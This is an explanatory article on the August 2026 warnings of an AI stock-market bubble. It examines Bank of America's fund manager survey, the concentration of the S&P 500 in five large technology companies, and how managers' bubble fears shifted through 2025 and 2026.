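# The August 2026 AI bubble warnings: Bank of America's fund manager survey and the concentration of the S&amp;P 500

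## What did the August 2026 reports say?

In August 2026, news outlets and investment websites warned that US shares might be in an artificial intelligence (AI) bubble, meaning that investors had bid up the shares of companies connected with AI far beyond what those companies' future earnings could justify. The warnings drew on Bank of America's monthly survey of professional investors and on figures for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Share prices were rising at the time, and both the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 companies, reached records that month, according to The Motley Fool's *The Stock Market Is Flashing a Warning Signal*.

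The warning joined three claims:

- Fund managers, who invest other people's money for a living, see an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets.
- Five technology companies (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet) have brought the S&P 500 to its most concentrated state in 60 years.
- The major US share indexes have risen more than 20% in twelve months.

### The warning in print

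The Indian newspaper Hindustan Times published *Stock market warning* (2026) on 26 August, eight days after the results of Bank of America's August survey reached the press. Its headline referred to a "60-year pattern" in the S&P 500, and the summary beneath it listed the five companies and mentioned "rising AI bubble fears".

The 60-year comparison was already in circulation by then. In The Motley Fool's *The S&P 500 Is Doing Something Not Seen in 60 Years* (2026), published on 16 July, Katie Brockman wrote that the ten largest companies made up roughly 40% of the index's value, the most since the mid-1960s, against about 27% during the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. Readers of the August summary could easily have taken the 60-year record to be about the five companies it listed, but Brockman was counting ten. *Is your core US equity allocation ready for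 what's next?*, from the large US investment firm Capital Group, puts the five largest companies at 30% of the index and the ten largest at over 39% at the end of July 2026. Deutsche Bank analysts had already given the 30% figure for the same five companies in September 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Brockman wrote her article for people who manage their own savings. Her publisher, The Motley Fool, sells subscriptions to its share recommendations. After the warning, she advised readers to own at least 50 shares from all parts of the market and to hold them for five years or more. The Motley Fool disclosed at the foot of the page that it owned and recommended the shares of all ten companies in her table. This background helps to explain the article's tone, but it doesn't make her figures wrong. She took the concentration figure from S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the index.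 The same publisher ran *If a Stock Market Crash Is Coming* (2026) on 19 August and *The Stock Market Is Closing in on Its Highest Valuation Ever* (2026) two days later. In October, Rich Duprey's *The Stock Market Has Done This Only Once Before* (2026), published on another investment site, described two signals that had coincided only once in 156 years. A writer who can choose among dozens of market statistics will usually find one at or near a record, so the rarity in such headlines is weaker evidence than it looks.

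By contrast, reports on the Bank of America survey itself emphasized the fund managers' optimism. Jonathan Jones (2026), in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*, and MarketWatch's *Fund manager have rarely been this bullish about stocks* (2026) both led with how "bullish" the managers were, meaning that they expected prices to rise. Barchart's *BofA Survey Shows Record Expectations for 'No Landing'* (2026) opened with their confidence that the US economy would keep growing. An AI bubble topped the managers' list of risks, but the share who put it there had fallen to 32%, from 45% in July. The phrase "rising AI bubble fears" therefore does not fit the survey, though fears may well have been rising among other people.

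### Share indexes and weights

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company, and a share index is a single number that tracks the prices of many shares. A company's market capitalisation, or market value, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. S&P Dow Jones Indices weights each company in the S&P 500 in proportion to its market value, leaving out shares that do not trade freely, such as large blocks that founders keep. A company's index weight is its percentage of the index's total value.

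If an index weighted by market value contains company A, worth $900 billion, and company B, worth $100 billion, A's weight is 90% and B's is 10%. If A's share price rises by 10%, the total goes from $1,000 billion to $1,090 billion and the index gains 9%. The same rise in B's price adds only 1%. If A instead doubles in value and B doesn't change, the index gains 90% and A's weight rises to about 95%, without the index company deciding to increase it.

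The real index works the same way with more companies. Based on the figures in Brockman's article, the five companies together made up about 30% of the S&P 500 in July 2026, and Nvidia accounted for roughly a quarter of their combined market value. Nvidia's weight in the index was therefore about 8%, so a 10% fall in its share price would lower the index by about 0.8% if all other prices stayed the same. A 20% fall in all five would lower it by 6%.

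These weights affect many people who never chose to buy shares in an AI company. An index fund copies an index, so one that follows the S&P 500 must hold each company in proportion to its weight. In the summer of 2026, about $30 of every $100 in such a fund was in the five companies. Capital Group's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk* makes this point to savers. The point is fair, but Capital Group makes its money from funds whose managers pick shares, so it competes with index funds.

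### The five companies and AI

The market values below come from Brockman's July article. They add up to about $19.5 trillion.

| Company | Market value, 14 July 2026 | Main connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.07 trillion | Designs the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models |
| Apple | $4.60 trillion | Sells phones and computers with AI features |
| Alphabet | $4.34 trillion | Develops the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power |
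| Microsoft | $2.87 trillion | Rents out computing power, sells AI features in its software and owns part of OpenAI |
| Amazon | $2.64 trillion | Rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic, another AI developer |

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Capital Group also counts Meta, Oracle and SpaceX among them. The hyperscalers are tied to Nvidia by their capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and machines. AI data centres have to be filled with chips, and Brady Enright, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, estimates that semiconductors account for about half of the cost of data centres. Much of that money goes to Nvidia. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years in which it expects to use them. When spending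 is growing quickly, it therefore affects Nvidia's profits sooner than the hyperscalers'.

If the hyperscalers cut their capital spending, Nvidia would immediately lose sales. The hyperscalers' own shares could rise or fall, because the cuts would save cash but might also suggest that demand for AI was weaker than they had expected.

Apple fits the warning least well. Bram Berkowitz, another Motley Fool writer, calls it the least exposed of the large technology companies because it has not invested significantly in AI infrastructure. The Motley Fool's *1 Thing All Long-Term Investors Need to Know About the Stock Market* (2026) says that all ten of the largest companies in the S&P 500 are involved in AI "in some way", but that is a loose test, since the tenth company in Brockman's July table was Berkshire Hathaway, an insurance and investment group. A bet on the five companies is largely a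 bet on AI, but Apple's $4.6 trillion value, nearly a quarter of their combined total, depends mostly on sales of phones and other devices.

### What people mean by a bubble

In a bubble, prices are far above what later profits can justify, and they stay there because investors expect them to keep rising. Suppose a company's future profits can support a share price of $40. An investor may still pay $100 for the share if she expects to sell it for $120. The price can stay that high as long as new buyers also expect to resell at a profit. Once enough of them doubt it, nothing supports the price above about $40.

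This definition depends on later profits, which nobody knows at the time. Two investors can agree on every current figure and still disagree about whether there is a bubble, because they expect different profits. Using current profits instead does not fully solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, separates valuation bubbles from earnings bubbles. Share prices run far ahead of profits in a valuation bubble, whereas in an earnings bubble prices may look reasonable beside profits that are too high to last. Nvidia's profits would be an example of the second kind if the hyperscalers turned out to be buying more chips than their customers will ever pay for.

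High or fast-rising prices alone do not make a bubble under either meaning. If share prices rise by 20% in a year and the profits companies will go on to earn are also 20% higher, shares are no more expensive relative to those profits than before.

### Did the indexes rise more than 20%?

The claim is roughly right for the S&P 500, but not equally so for every major index. Oninvest's *Overheating signal* reports that the S&P 500 reached a then-record 6,427 on 31 July 2025. A figure shown alongside Duprey's article puts its close in early October 2026 at 7,722, which is a 20% gain over fourteen months.

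Closing levels from 26 August 2025, exactly a year before the Hindustan Times article, are a better starting point. The S&P 500 closed at about 6,470, the Dow at about 45,400 and the Nasdaq-100 at about 23,500. The Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, while the better-known Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the companies there. By early October 2026, the Nasdaq-100 had gained about 31%, the S&P 500 about 19% and the Dow about 13%.

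These gains are measured to October, so they are only a rough guide to the gains when the warning appeared in August. For a 20% yearly gain on 26 August 2026, the S&P 500 needed to stand at about 7,760. It could easily have done so, since that is less than 1% above its October level. The Dow needed to stand at about 54,500 and then lose 6% in the following five weeks. That is also possible, since the Dow had set a record in August, but it requires a larger fall than the S&P 500 would have needed. Some of the yearly gain came shortly before the warning. By 19 August the S&P 500 had risen 6% since late July, the Nasdaq Composite 9% and the Dow 4%, according to The Motley Fool. All three had gained at least 10% since the start of the year by 10 August, according to The Motley Fool's *The Stock Market Is on the Verge of Doing Something*.

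The indexes' gains differ because technology companies dominate the Nasdaq indexes, while the Dow holds only 30 companies and weights them by share price, so a company with a high share price counts for more than a larger company with a low one. A gain of 20% is not unusual by recent standards, since the S&P 500 rose by more than that in both 2023 and 2024.

### Measurements and inferences

The warning includes three measurements: the percentage of fund managers who named an AI bubble as the top risk, the weight of the largest companies in the S&P 500, and the change in the indexes over a year. The survey figure measures how many managers ranked an AI bubble above the other listed risks, not how likely they thought it was. The same managers held unusually large amounts of shares, which would be odd if most of them expected a crash soon.

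The rest is inference, including the idea that the three figures strengthen one another. They are not fully independent, because one event can produce all three. When the share prices of the largest companies rise faster than the rest, their weights go up and so does the index, as when company A doubled in the example above, and fund managers would naturally worry more about a bubble after such a rise. The figures also did not come from a single study; journalists and commentators combined them. The survey does not measure concentration, and Bank of America compared the AI companies with past bubbles in a separate report in May, which *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble* (Gary Jackson, 2026) describes.

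The largest inference is that a concentrated, rising market is headed for a loss. Capital Group argues at length that concentration is a risk, but also writes that it is "not a timing tool". The five companies' weights can be used to calculate how far the index would fall if their shares fell. Whether the shares will fall depends mostly on the profits that AI brings the companies, and none of the three figures contains information about profits.

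## How does the Bank of America survey work, and what did it find in August 2026?

Every month Bank of America asks around two hundred professional investors what they own, what they expect and what worries them most. Michael Hartnett, the bank's chief investment strategist, and his team publish the answers as the Global Fund Manager Survey. In August 2026 managers answered from Friday the 7th to Thursday the 13th, and the press had the results on Tuesday the 18th, which is the survey's usual schedule.

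The S&P 500 hit a record high on the last day of the poll. Investors grew more cautious afterwards as yields on long-term bonds rose, according to Bilanz's *KI-Boom und Aktien* (2026), a Bloomberg report in a Swiss business magazine. The answers therefore reflect the mood at a market high and were about two weeks old when the Hindustan Times printed its warning.

### Who answers

Investors volunteer for the survey by contacting Hartnett or a Bank of America sales representative, and everyone who answers in a given month receives that month's full results. The respondents are therefore not a random sample of the world's fund managers, and the panel probably leans towards investors who already deal with the bank.

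BofA Securities' *Global Fund Manager Survey* (2025), the bank's full report for March 2025, breaks down the 171 people who answered the global questions that month by job and employer. There were 79 portfolio managers, 55 asset allocators, strategists or economists, and 31 chief investment officers. Of the 171, 71 worked in mutual funds and similar products for savers, 56 ran money for institutions such as pension funds and insurers, and 18 worked for hedge funds or trading desks. Nearly a fifth had no money under their direct control.

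The published percentages are shares of respondents, so a manager of $200 million counts as much as a manager of $10 billion. The respondents are also a small part of the market. Together they managed $525 billion in August 2026, about a tenth of Nvidia's value.

The press reported two sample sizes for August. Jones reported 180 panellists managing $525 billion, while Zhitongcaijing's *Bank of America investigation reveals "no landing" carnival is approaching the limit* reported 203 managers with $581 billion for the same seven days. Both are probably right, because the bank asks one set of questions about the whole world and another about particular regions, and some participants answer only the regional set. In May 2026, according to BofA Securities' *Asia Fund Manager Survey* (2026), 200 people took part and 170 of them answered the global questions. In August 2012, BofA Merrill Lynch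 likewise counted 232 participants overall and 173 in the global survey. On this reading, 23 of August's 203 managers answered only regional questions, and the result on the AI bubble comes from the other 180.

The panel used to be larger. In October 2021 a record 430 people with $1.3 trillion took part, and 380 of them answered the global questions, according to Hartnett, Jones and colleagues (2021). Calling managers in August 2026 the most optimistic "since 2021" therefore compares 180 people with a group about twice that size. Some of the difference between the two dates could come from who left the panel rather than from managers changing their minds.

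Writers also disagree about how old the survey is. Jones dates it to 1998, Fortune (2022) to 1995, and McIntyre (2011), in *Global Investors Turn To Equities As Equities Turn To Records*, to April 2001. The likely explanation is that the bank added questions over the years and each writer took the starting date of a different one. Its data begin in 1994 for expectations about economic growth, around 1998 for cash, in 2001 for holdings of shares and in July 2011 for tail risks. (Fortune's date is a year later than the start of the growth data, and the reason for that is unclear.)

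The survey's cash figures cover the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, but its tail-risk answers cover neither. Nobody can therefore look up whether fund managers named an internet bubble as their biggest worry in 1999, or how they invested if they did.

### How answers become headline numbers

Most fund managers have a benchmark, an index or fixed mix of assets against which clients judge their results. A manager is overweight in shares if they make up a larger proportion of her fund than of her benchmark, underweight if they make up a smaller proportion, and neutral if the proportions are equal. The bank calculates "net overweight" by subtracting the percentage of managers who are underweight from the percentage who are overweight.

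In August 2026, a net 56% of managers were overweight in shares. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight, meaning they hold less in shares than their benchmark. Different splits can produce the same figure, so a net 56% could mean that 70% were overweight, 16% neutral and 14% underweight. It could also mean that 56% were overweight and the rest neutral, or that 78% were overweight and 22% underweight.

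A net figure also leaves out the size of each manager's bet. A manager who is one percentage point above her benchmark counts as much as one who is twenty points above. Portfolio Adviser's *Equity overweight surges to highest level since 2021 in BofA survey* describes managers as "pushing their overweight to 27%" in US shares. The 27% is the percentage of managers who were overweight minus the percentage who were underweight, not the amount by which their holdings exceeded their benchmarks.

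The 56% may not represent all the fund managers surveyed. The reports of August 2026 attribute it to fund managers in general, but in 2011 the bank attributed the equivalent figure to asset allocators, the people who decide how to divide money among shares, bonds and cash. If only asset allocators answer this question today, the figure is based on far fewer than 180 people.

The bank uses a simpler count for tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. Each manager picks the one they consider the biggest, and the bank reports the percentage who picked each. According to 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *美银调查*, the four leading answers in August added up to 90%, which is consistent with one pick per manager.

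Each manager can name only one biggest tail risk, so the share naming an AI bubble also depends on how worried managers are about other risks. Suppose 100 managers all see a 10% chance of an AI crash, and 45 of them name it as the biggest tail risk in July. The bond market then becomes unsettled, and by August 13 of the 45 decide that bonds are the greater danger. The share naming AI falls to 32%, although every manager still puts the chance of an AI crash at 10%. The share can also rise only because a different worry has faded. In March 2025, 2% of managers named an AI bubble, while 55% named a trade war. The other 98% did not necessarily think AI shares were fairly priced.

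A respondent who sees a 3% chance of an AI crash counts the same as one who sees a 30% chance, if both consider it the biggest tail risk. The result also does not show how many managers believe AI shares are already in a bubble. Strictly speaking, a manager who was sure a crash was coming would not call it a tail risk, because it would be the outcome she expected.

The ranking also depends on which options the bank offers. In August the bank listed a "disorderly rise in bond yields" and a second wave of inflation as separate risks; 27% of managers chose the first and 25% the second. The two are closely related, because investors usually demand higher yields when they expect prices to rise faster. A single option covering both might have drawn as much as 52% of the answers, which would have put the AI bubble a distant second and changed the headlines.

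Sampling error is another reason not to rely on the ranking. About 58 of the 180 managers chose an AI bubble and about 49 chose bond yields, so the gap between first and second place was about nine people. For a random sample of 180, the usual margin of error on a result of 32% is about 7 percentage points either way. The fall from 45% in July is less likely to be due to chance. If July's panel was about as large, two random samples would seldom differ by more than 10 points by chance alone, and these results differed by 13. However, the panel is not a random sample, so these margins are only a rough guide.

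### The August results

Managers gave optimistic answers to almost every question about their holdings and expectations. A net 56% were overweight in shares, the highest figure since November 2021, and overweight managers had outnumbered underweight ones for 14 months in a row. For US shares alone, the net figure was 27%, the highest since December 2024. Managers kept an average of 3.5% of their funds in cash, the sixth-lowest level since 1998. That was low enough to trigger the bank's cash rule, one of two sell signals then in force. In October 1998, during a sharp fall in share prices, average cash holdings had reached 10.3%.

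A record 56% of managers expected "no landing", in which the world economy keeps growing over the next twelve months without a marked slowdown. Another 34% expected a mild slowdown and 4% a severe one. A net 37% expected company profits to grow by at least 10% in the next year, the most since August 2021. Most expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to leave interest rates unchanged until after the November elections.

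Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. While 56% of managers expected no landing, 49% expected stagflation, meaning below-average growth and above-average inflation. Those figures add up to 105%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 5% gave both answers. They may have meant that growth would stay weak without getting weaker. A month's results are quick replies to separate questions and do not necessarily form one consistent forecast.

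Hartnett did not share the investors' optimism. Bilanz reported that he and his colleagues summed up the consensus as a list of things investors were sure would not happen, including a cut in AI spending, and advised clients to pull back or move into safer shares instead of buying more. Their suggested trades included buying shares in companies that sell everyday goods and betting against technology shares. The reasoning behind such advice is that when nearly everyone already owns shares, few buyers remain to push prices higher.

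The table below compares some of the August answers with July's. Most of the July figures come from Jones and Zhitongcaijing. The July figure for company debt comes from 许 (Xu), in *美银全球基金经理调查*, the fullest press account of the August results.

| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | 45% | 32% |
| A disorderly rise in bond yields is the biggest tail risk | 14% | 27% |
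| Owning semiconductor shares is the most crowded trade | 82% | 53% |
| No hyperscaler will announce a capex cut in 2026 | 61% | 71% |
| Companies have too much debt (net) | 7% | 19% |
| Average cash holding | 3.6% | 3.5% |

In the same month that the share of managers who put an AI bubble first fell, fewer managers thought that too many investors were piling into chip companies, more expected spending on data centres to continue, and holdings of shares rose. The press warning did not mention these changes.

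The result on crowded trades also fits poorly with a warning about five companies. The bank asks managers which position they think too many investors hold at once. The most common answer was "long" semiconductors, which means owning chip makers' shares in the hope that they rise. Only 11% chose the "Magnificent 7", which is the five companies plus Meta and the carmaker Tesla. Nvidia belongs to both categories, but the semiconductor industry also includes many companies outside the S&P 500. Managers who worried about crowding in August were mostly thinking of chip makers around the world, and much less of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet.

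The share of managers who named bond yields as the biggest tail risk rose by 13 percentage points, while the share who named an AI bubble fell by 13 points. We can't tell from these totals how many managers switched from one to the other, because some could have moved from AI to inflation while others moved from inflation to bonds, and the panel changes from month to month.

The switch, if it happened, may also be smaller than it looks, because the AI boom could itself drive bond yields up. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. When companies and governments want to borrow more than investors are ready to lend, bond prices fall and yields rise. Large technology companies had issued close to $220 billion of debt in 2026 by the time of the survey, according to Zhitongcaijing, much of it to pay for data centres. Higher yields make new data centres more expensive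 to finance and reduce what investors will pay today for profits expected years from now. A manager who worried about AI companies' borrowing could reasonably have picked either answer.

The bank also asked fund managers what was most likely to cause a systemic credit event, meaning a wave of defaults or a freeze in lending that spreads through the financial system. Hyperscaler capex came first with 38%, ahead of private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) with 23%. As with the tail-risk question, the answers rank the possible causes but don't show how likely the managers think such an event is.

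Baxter (2026), in *Why fund managers are unshakeably bullish*, reports that 58% of managers thought AI would not disrupt the labour market before 2028. Part of the case for very large AI profits is that employers will pay for systems that do the work of their staff. If the managers are right about the timing, that income is at least a year or two away, while companies are already spending on data centres.

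### Fear of a bubble and holdings of shares

Xu calls it contradictory to worry about a bubble but refuse to sell, and Zhitongcaijing calls the survey's results a paradox. Six months earlier, in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*, Cingari (2026) had already described a "striking contradiction" between record concern that companies were overinvesting and very high optimism.

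Part of the gap could arise because different managers hold the two views. That can't explain all of it, provided that the same managers answered both questions, because some who named an AI bubble were not underweight in shares. A net 56% overweight means that at most 22% of managers were underweight. Even if all of those had named an AI bubble, another 10% of the panel, or about 18 people, named it while holding at least as many shares as their benchmarks. The true number is probably a good deal higher.

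For those managers, the two answers can be consistent. Suppose a manager sees a 15% chance that an AI crash takes the whole market down by 40% within a year, and an 85% chance that the market gains 15%. Her expected return from shares is 0.85 × 15% minus 0.15 × 40%, or 6.75%. If cash pays 4%, shares are the better choice on average, even though an AI crash is the first tail risk she would name. With these numbers, she should prefer cash only if she puts the chance of a crash above 20%. Whether her holdings make sense depends on that probability, which the tail-risk question doesn't measure.

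Clients compare a fund manager with her benchmark, so average returns are not all that matters to her. Suppose her benchmark is entirely shares and she moves a tenth of her fund into cash at 4%. If shares rise by 20%, she earns 18.4% and falls 1.6 points behind. If they fall by 40%, she loses 35.6% and finishes 4.4 points ahead. One crash would therefore make up for more than two years of lagging behind, but her clients may not stay that long. It is also easier for a manager to explain losses that everyone else shared than to explain why she alone missed a boom.

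Short horizons add to the pressure. In March 2025 the average respondent had a horizon of 7.3 months, and about a third had horizons of three months or less. A manager with a three-month horizon can believe that AI shares are far too expensive and still own them if she doubts they will fall this quarter. She may also believe she can sell before other managers do, though they can't all sell first.

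Fear of falling behind a benchmark explains why a worried manager would hold as many shares as the benchmark, but not why she would be overweight, which means holding more. If prices collapse, an overweight manager loses money and also does worse than her benchmark. The most natural explanation for the high net figure is that most managers expected shares to rise. Their forecasts for profits and the economy support this.

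As a group, managers increased their holdings of technology shares in August, and technology was among the areas in which they were most overweight. Some managers who were overweight in stocks overall were probably still avoiding AI, for instance by buying banks and selling chip makers. The answers are self-reported, and the bank's published results do not include the managers' actual portfolios, but it is hard to see why many of them would overstate their technology holdings.

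The answers about AI spending are easier to reconcile. Managers most often chose hyperscaler capex as the likely cause of a credit event, while 71% expected no hyperscaler to announce a capex cut in the rest of 2026. That forecast covered less than five months, and continued spending would build up the debt that a later credit event would require. A manager who was confident that the hyperscalers would keep spending could therefore have been more worried about the credit market.

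## How has fund managers' fear of an AI bubble changed since 2025?

In August 2025, 14% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. The share rose to 45% that November, fell to 5% in April 2026 and was back at 45% in July. It was 32% in the August reports and 34% in November.

These swings are too large to be sampling error, but they don't all reflect changing views of AI, because each manager can name only one risk. Bank of America also asks questions about AI that don't make managers choose between risks. Comparing the answers to both kinds of question helps show which swings were about AI.

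### Four questions about AI

Asked directly in August 2025, 41% of managers said AI shares were in a bubble, up from 37% in July, and 52% said they were not, according to *Fund managers stay bullish despite tariff and AI fears* (2025), from the British investment platform interactive investor. If the same managers also answered the tail-risk question, at least 27% of them thought AI shares were in a bubble but considered something else a bigger danger.

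The bank also asks whether companies invest too much or too little, and reports the net share of managers who say too much. The question covers companies in general, but Cingari described the answers as a judgement on investment in AI. That is probably right about the managers' reasons, since the bank's own analysts linked the result to the AI boom.

In June 2026 the bank asked fund managers what stage AI shares had reached. 卜 (Bu) reported in *高处不胜寒？* that 56% chose "boom", when a rally speeds up and investors buy for fear of missing out. Another 21% chose "euphoria", when valuations are extreme, and 9% chose "profit-taking", when large investors begin to sell.

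These labels match three of the five stages in a well-known account of bubbles based on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky: displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. In that account a boom is an early part of the bubble, so the 56% were not necessarily calling AI shares fairly priced. Comparing the 21% who chose "euphoria" with the 41% who had seen a bubble a year earlier therefore doesn't show that fear had halved.

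The tail-risk question has the longest run of answers. The table covers eleven of the sixteen surveys from August 2025 to November 2026.

| Survey | Named an AI bubble | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 14% | Trade war that causes a global recession (29%) |
| October 2025 | 33% | AI bubble |
| November 2025 | 45% | AI bubble |
| February 2026 | – | AI bubble |
| April 2026 | 5% | Geopolitical conflict (44%) |
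| June 2026 | 28% | Second wave of inflation (34%) |
| July 2026 | 45% | AI bubble |
| August 2026 | 32% | AI bubble |
| September 2026 | 28% | Disorderly rise in bond yields (33%) |
| October 2026 | 23% | Disorderly rise in bond yields (31%) |
| November 2026 | 34% | AI bubble |

### The rise in late 2025

In the summer of 2025, managers were mostly worried about President Trump's tariffs. The share who named a trade war as the biggest tail risk fell from 47% in June to 29% in August. The share who named an AI bubble then rose from 14% in August to 33% in October, and some of that increase could have come from managers who no longer put trade first.

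However, the question about whether AI stocks are in a bubble has no competing options, and the proportion of managers who said yes also rose, from 41% to 54%, so they really had become more suspicious of AI stocks. The change seems to have been quick, since nearly half had still dismissed the idea of a bubble in September, according to the trading platform Longport.

AI news that autumn gave fund managers reasons to fear a bubble. OpenAI made large deals with Oracle and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and technology shares rose to records. The business site Quartz reported that some of the deals were circular, meaning that a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Similar arrangements had inflated sales during the dot-com boom. Meanwhile, other worries were receding. Concern about a global recession was at its lowest since February 2022, according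 to Baxter (2025), in *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism*.

Between October and November 2025, the share of fund managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk rose from 33% to 45%, while the share who thought AI shares were in a bubble slipped from 54% to 53% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*). The 12-point rise can't have come from more managers believing in a bubble. Either managers who already believed in one had become more afraid of it, or some of them had stopped worrying about another risk.

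The answers about overinvestment point to the first explanation. In November a net 20% of managers said companies were investing too much, the first time since August 2005 that managers had on balance said so. The bank attributed this to the size of the AI spending boom and the way companies were financing it. Lichtenberg also describes a fall in technology shares on 18 November, but it came too late to affect the answers because the poll had closed on the 13th.

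"For the first time in 20 years" is accurate but easy to misread, because the data on this question go back only to 2005, according to Cingari. The previous positive reading came in the first year of the record. For most of the period since then, managers on balance thought that companies invested too little or about the right amount. The record doesn't include the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more cable than they could use, so nobody can use it to check whether fund managers objected at the time.

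### Spending worries, then a war

Concern about spending grew over the winter. In February 2026, nearly a third of managers said companies were overinvesting, a record high, and about 35% wanted companies to improve their balance sheets, which usually means reducing debt. *Why fund managers are 'uber-bullish' despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) reports that an AI bubble was again the most commonly cited tail risk, but doesn't give a percentage.

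A second Bank of America survey, of credit investors, who lend to companies by buying their bonds, gave a similar result that month. Bloomberg's *'AI Bubble' Becomes Credit's Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reported on 24 February that 23% of those who buy the safer kinds of corporate debt named an AI bubble as their top concern, up from 9% in December. This suggests that the February worry was not limited to one panel. The 23% in October's Global Fund Manager Survey is a separate figure, from different respondents.

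The credit survey also showed that few investors were worried about geopolitics. Four days after Bloomberg's report, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By April, 44% of fund managers named geopolitical conflict as the biggest tail risk, and only 5% named an AI bubble.

This is the clearest case of one worry replacing another. AI had ranked first only two months earlier, so the 5% figure is weak evidence that managers had become more confident about AI.

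In June, *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers* (Dew, 2026) reported that the risk had grown by more than 400% in two months. The figure did rise from 5% to 28%, an increase of 460%, but it started from a low in April, when the war had pushed almost everything else down. The June figure was still more than a third lower than in November 2025.

It is hard to tell how much of the June increase was about AI. The share of managers naming geopolitical conflict fell 32 points, from 44% to 12%, while the share naming AI rose 23 points. If the managers who stopped naming the conflict had spread across the other risks in the same proportions as everyone else, the AI share would have risen only to about 8%. Fear of an AI bubble may have grown a great deal between April and June, or many of the managers who had switched to the conflict may have named AI in February and then gone back to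 it. February's ranking makes the second explanation plausible, and both may be partly true.

Managers also invested more cautiously in June, cutting their net overweight in shares from 50% to 38% and in technology from 33% to 26%. However, only 9% thought share prices already fully reflected the benefits of AI. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that AI shares were far too expensive, though a manager may expect more gains from AI and still fear that prices will later fall sharply.

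In July the share of managers naming an AI bubble rose another 17 points to 45%, and other answers suggest that the increase reflected growing concern about AI. Hyperscaler capex became the managers' most common choice as the likely source of a systemic credit event that month, and a record 82% called owning semiconductor shares the most crowded trade.

### Bond yields take first place

In September 2026, a disorderly rise in bond yields replaced an AI bubble as the tail risk fund managers named most often, by 33% to 28%. Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reported the change. It followed a jump in the share of managers who expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates before the US midterm elections in November, which Bu reported rose from 22% in August to 41% in September.

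The elections added to the worry about bonds. The share of managers who expected the Democrats to win both houses of Congress rose from 23% to 31%, and 45% thought this would push bond yields up and share prices down, probably because they expected more government borrowing.

Managers were at least as worried about AI spending as before. A net 33% said companies were overinvesting, equalling February's record, and the share who saw hyperscaler capex as the most likely source of a credit event rose from 38% to 42%. September's change in the top-ranked risk was mostly due to concern about bonds. The share naming an AI bubble had fallen by only 4 points, a change that chance could easily produce in a panel of this size.

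The October decline was different because a shift to bond yields can't explain it. The share of managers naming AI fell 5 points to 23%, but the share naming bond yields also fell slightly, to 31%. Managers had also been buying technology stocks, and a net 37% were overweight in the sector, up from 30% in September and the most since August 2020. Some of them may have become less worried about AI, although the 5-point change could again be chance, since only 161 people took part.

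### After the elections

The November poll ran from the 6th to the 12th, just after the elections. *Bank of America* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, puts concern about an AI bubble at 34%, up from 23%, and concern about bond yields at 13%. Concern about bond yields fell by more than the 11 points that concern about AI gained, so on these two figures alone, the fall could account for the whole rise.

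The other answers make that unlikely. A net 38% of managers said companies were overinvesting, a record. The net overweight in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. According to HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, while 42% preferred stronger balance sheets and 33% wanted more money paid out to shareholders. Hartnett read the answers as a message that companies should pause their AI spending.

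The elections may have contributed in two ways. Once they were over, managers had one less reason to fear a jump in bond yields. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) also reported that technology shares had tumbled in the preceding weeks because investors worried that data-centre spending might slow after the vote. Here the political news affected the outlook for AI itself rather than distracting managers from it.

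The 34% probably understates how much AI dominated the November answers. The second most common tail risk, a credit event at a hyperscaler, is also a worry about AI. It ranked above bond yields, so at least 13% of managers must have chosen it, which brings the two AI answers to at least 47% combined. In August, the top three tail risks took 84% of the answers and the fourth took only 6%. A hyperscaler credit event, if the bank offered it at all that month, therefore drew no more than 6%, and the two AI answers together drew no more than 38%. The AI bubble share alone rose only from 32% in August to 34% in November, so it misses most of this increase.

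### Did managers expect a bubble in 2027?

In October 2026, about 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to *美银调查拉响"拥挤警报* (2026), from the Chinese financial website JRJ. That would be an odd question, since 53% of managers had said eleven months earlier that AI shares were already in a bubble. JRJ could have misreported a question about whether the bubble would burst in 2027.

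This is unlikely to be one translator's mistake, however, because TMTPost's *美银调查：投资者科技股配置达2020年以来最高* describes the result in almost the same terms. *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027* (García Villarejo, 2026) also describes fear of a bubble in 2027, not of a crash. All three reports may have relied on the same news agency story, so their agreement doesn't establish the bank's exact wording. JRJ is also careless with at least one other detail, since it gives a July date for a reading on crowded trades that Bu reported in June.

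The literal meaning fits the managers' behaviour better, because they had just raised their technology holdings to a six-year high. A manager who thought a bubble had yet to form might buy technology shares because she expected prices to rise much further. One who expected a collapse in 2027 would have less reason to buy in October 2026, unless she was confident of selling in time.

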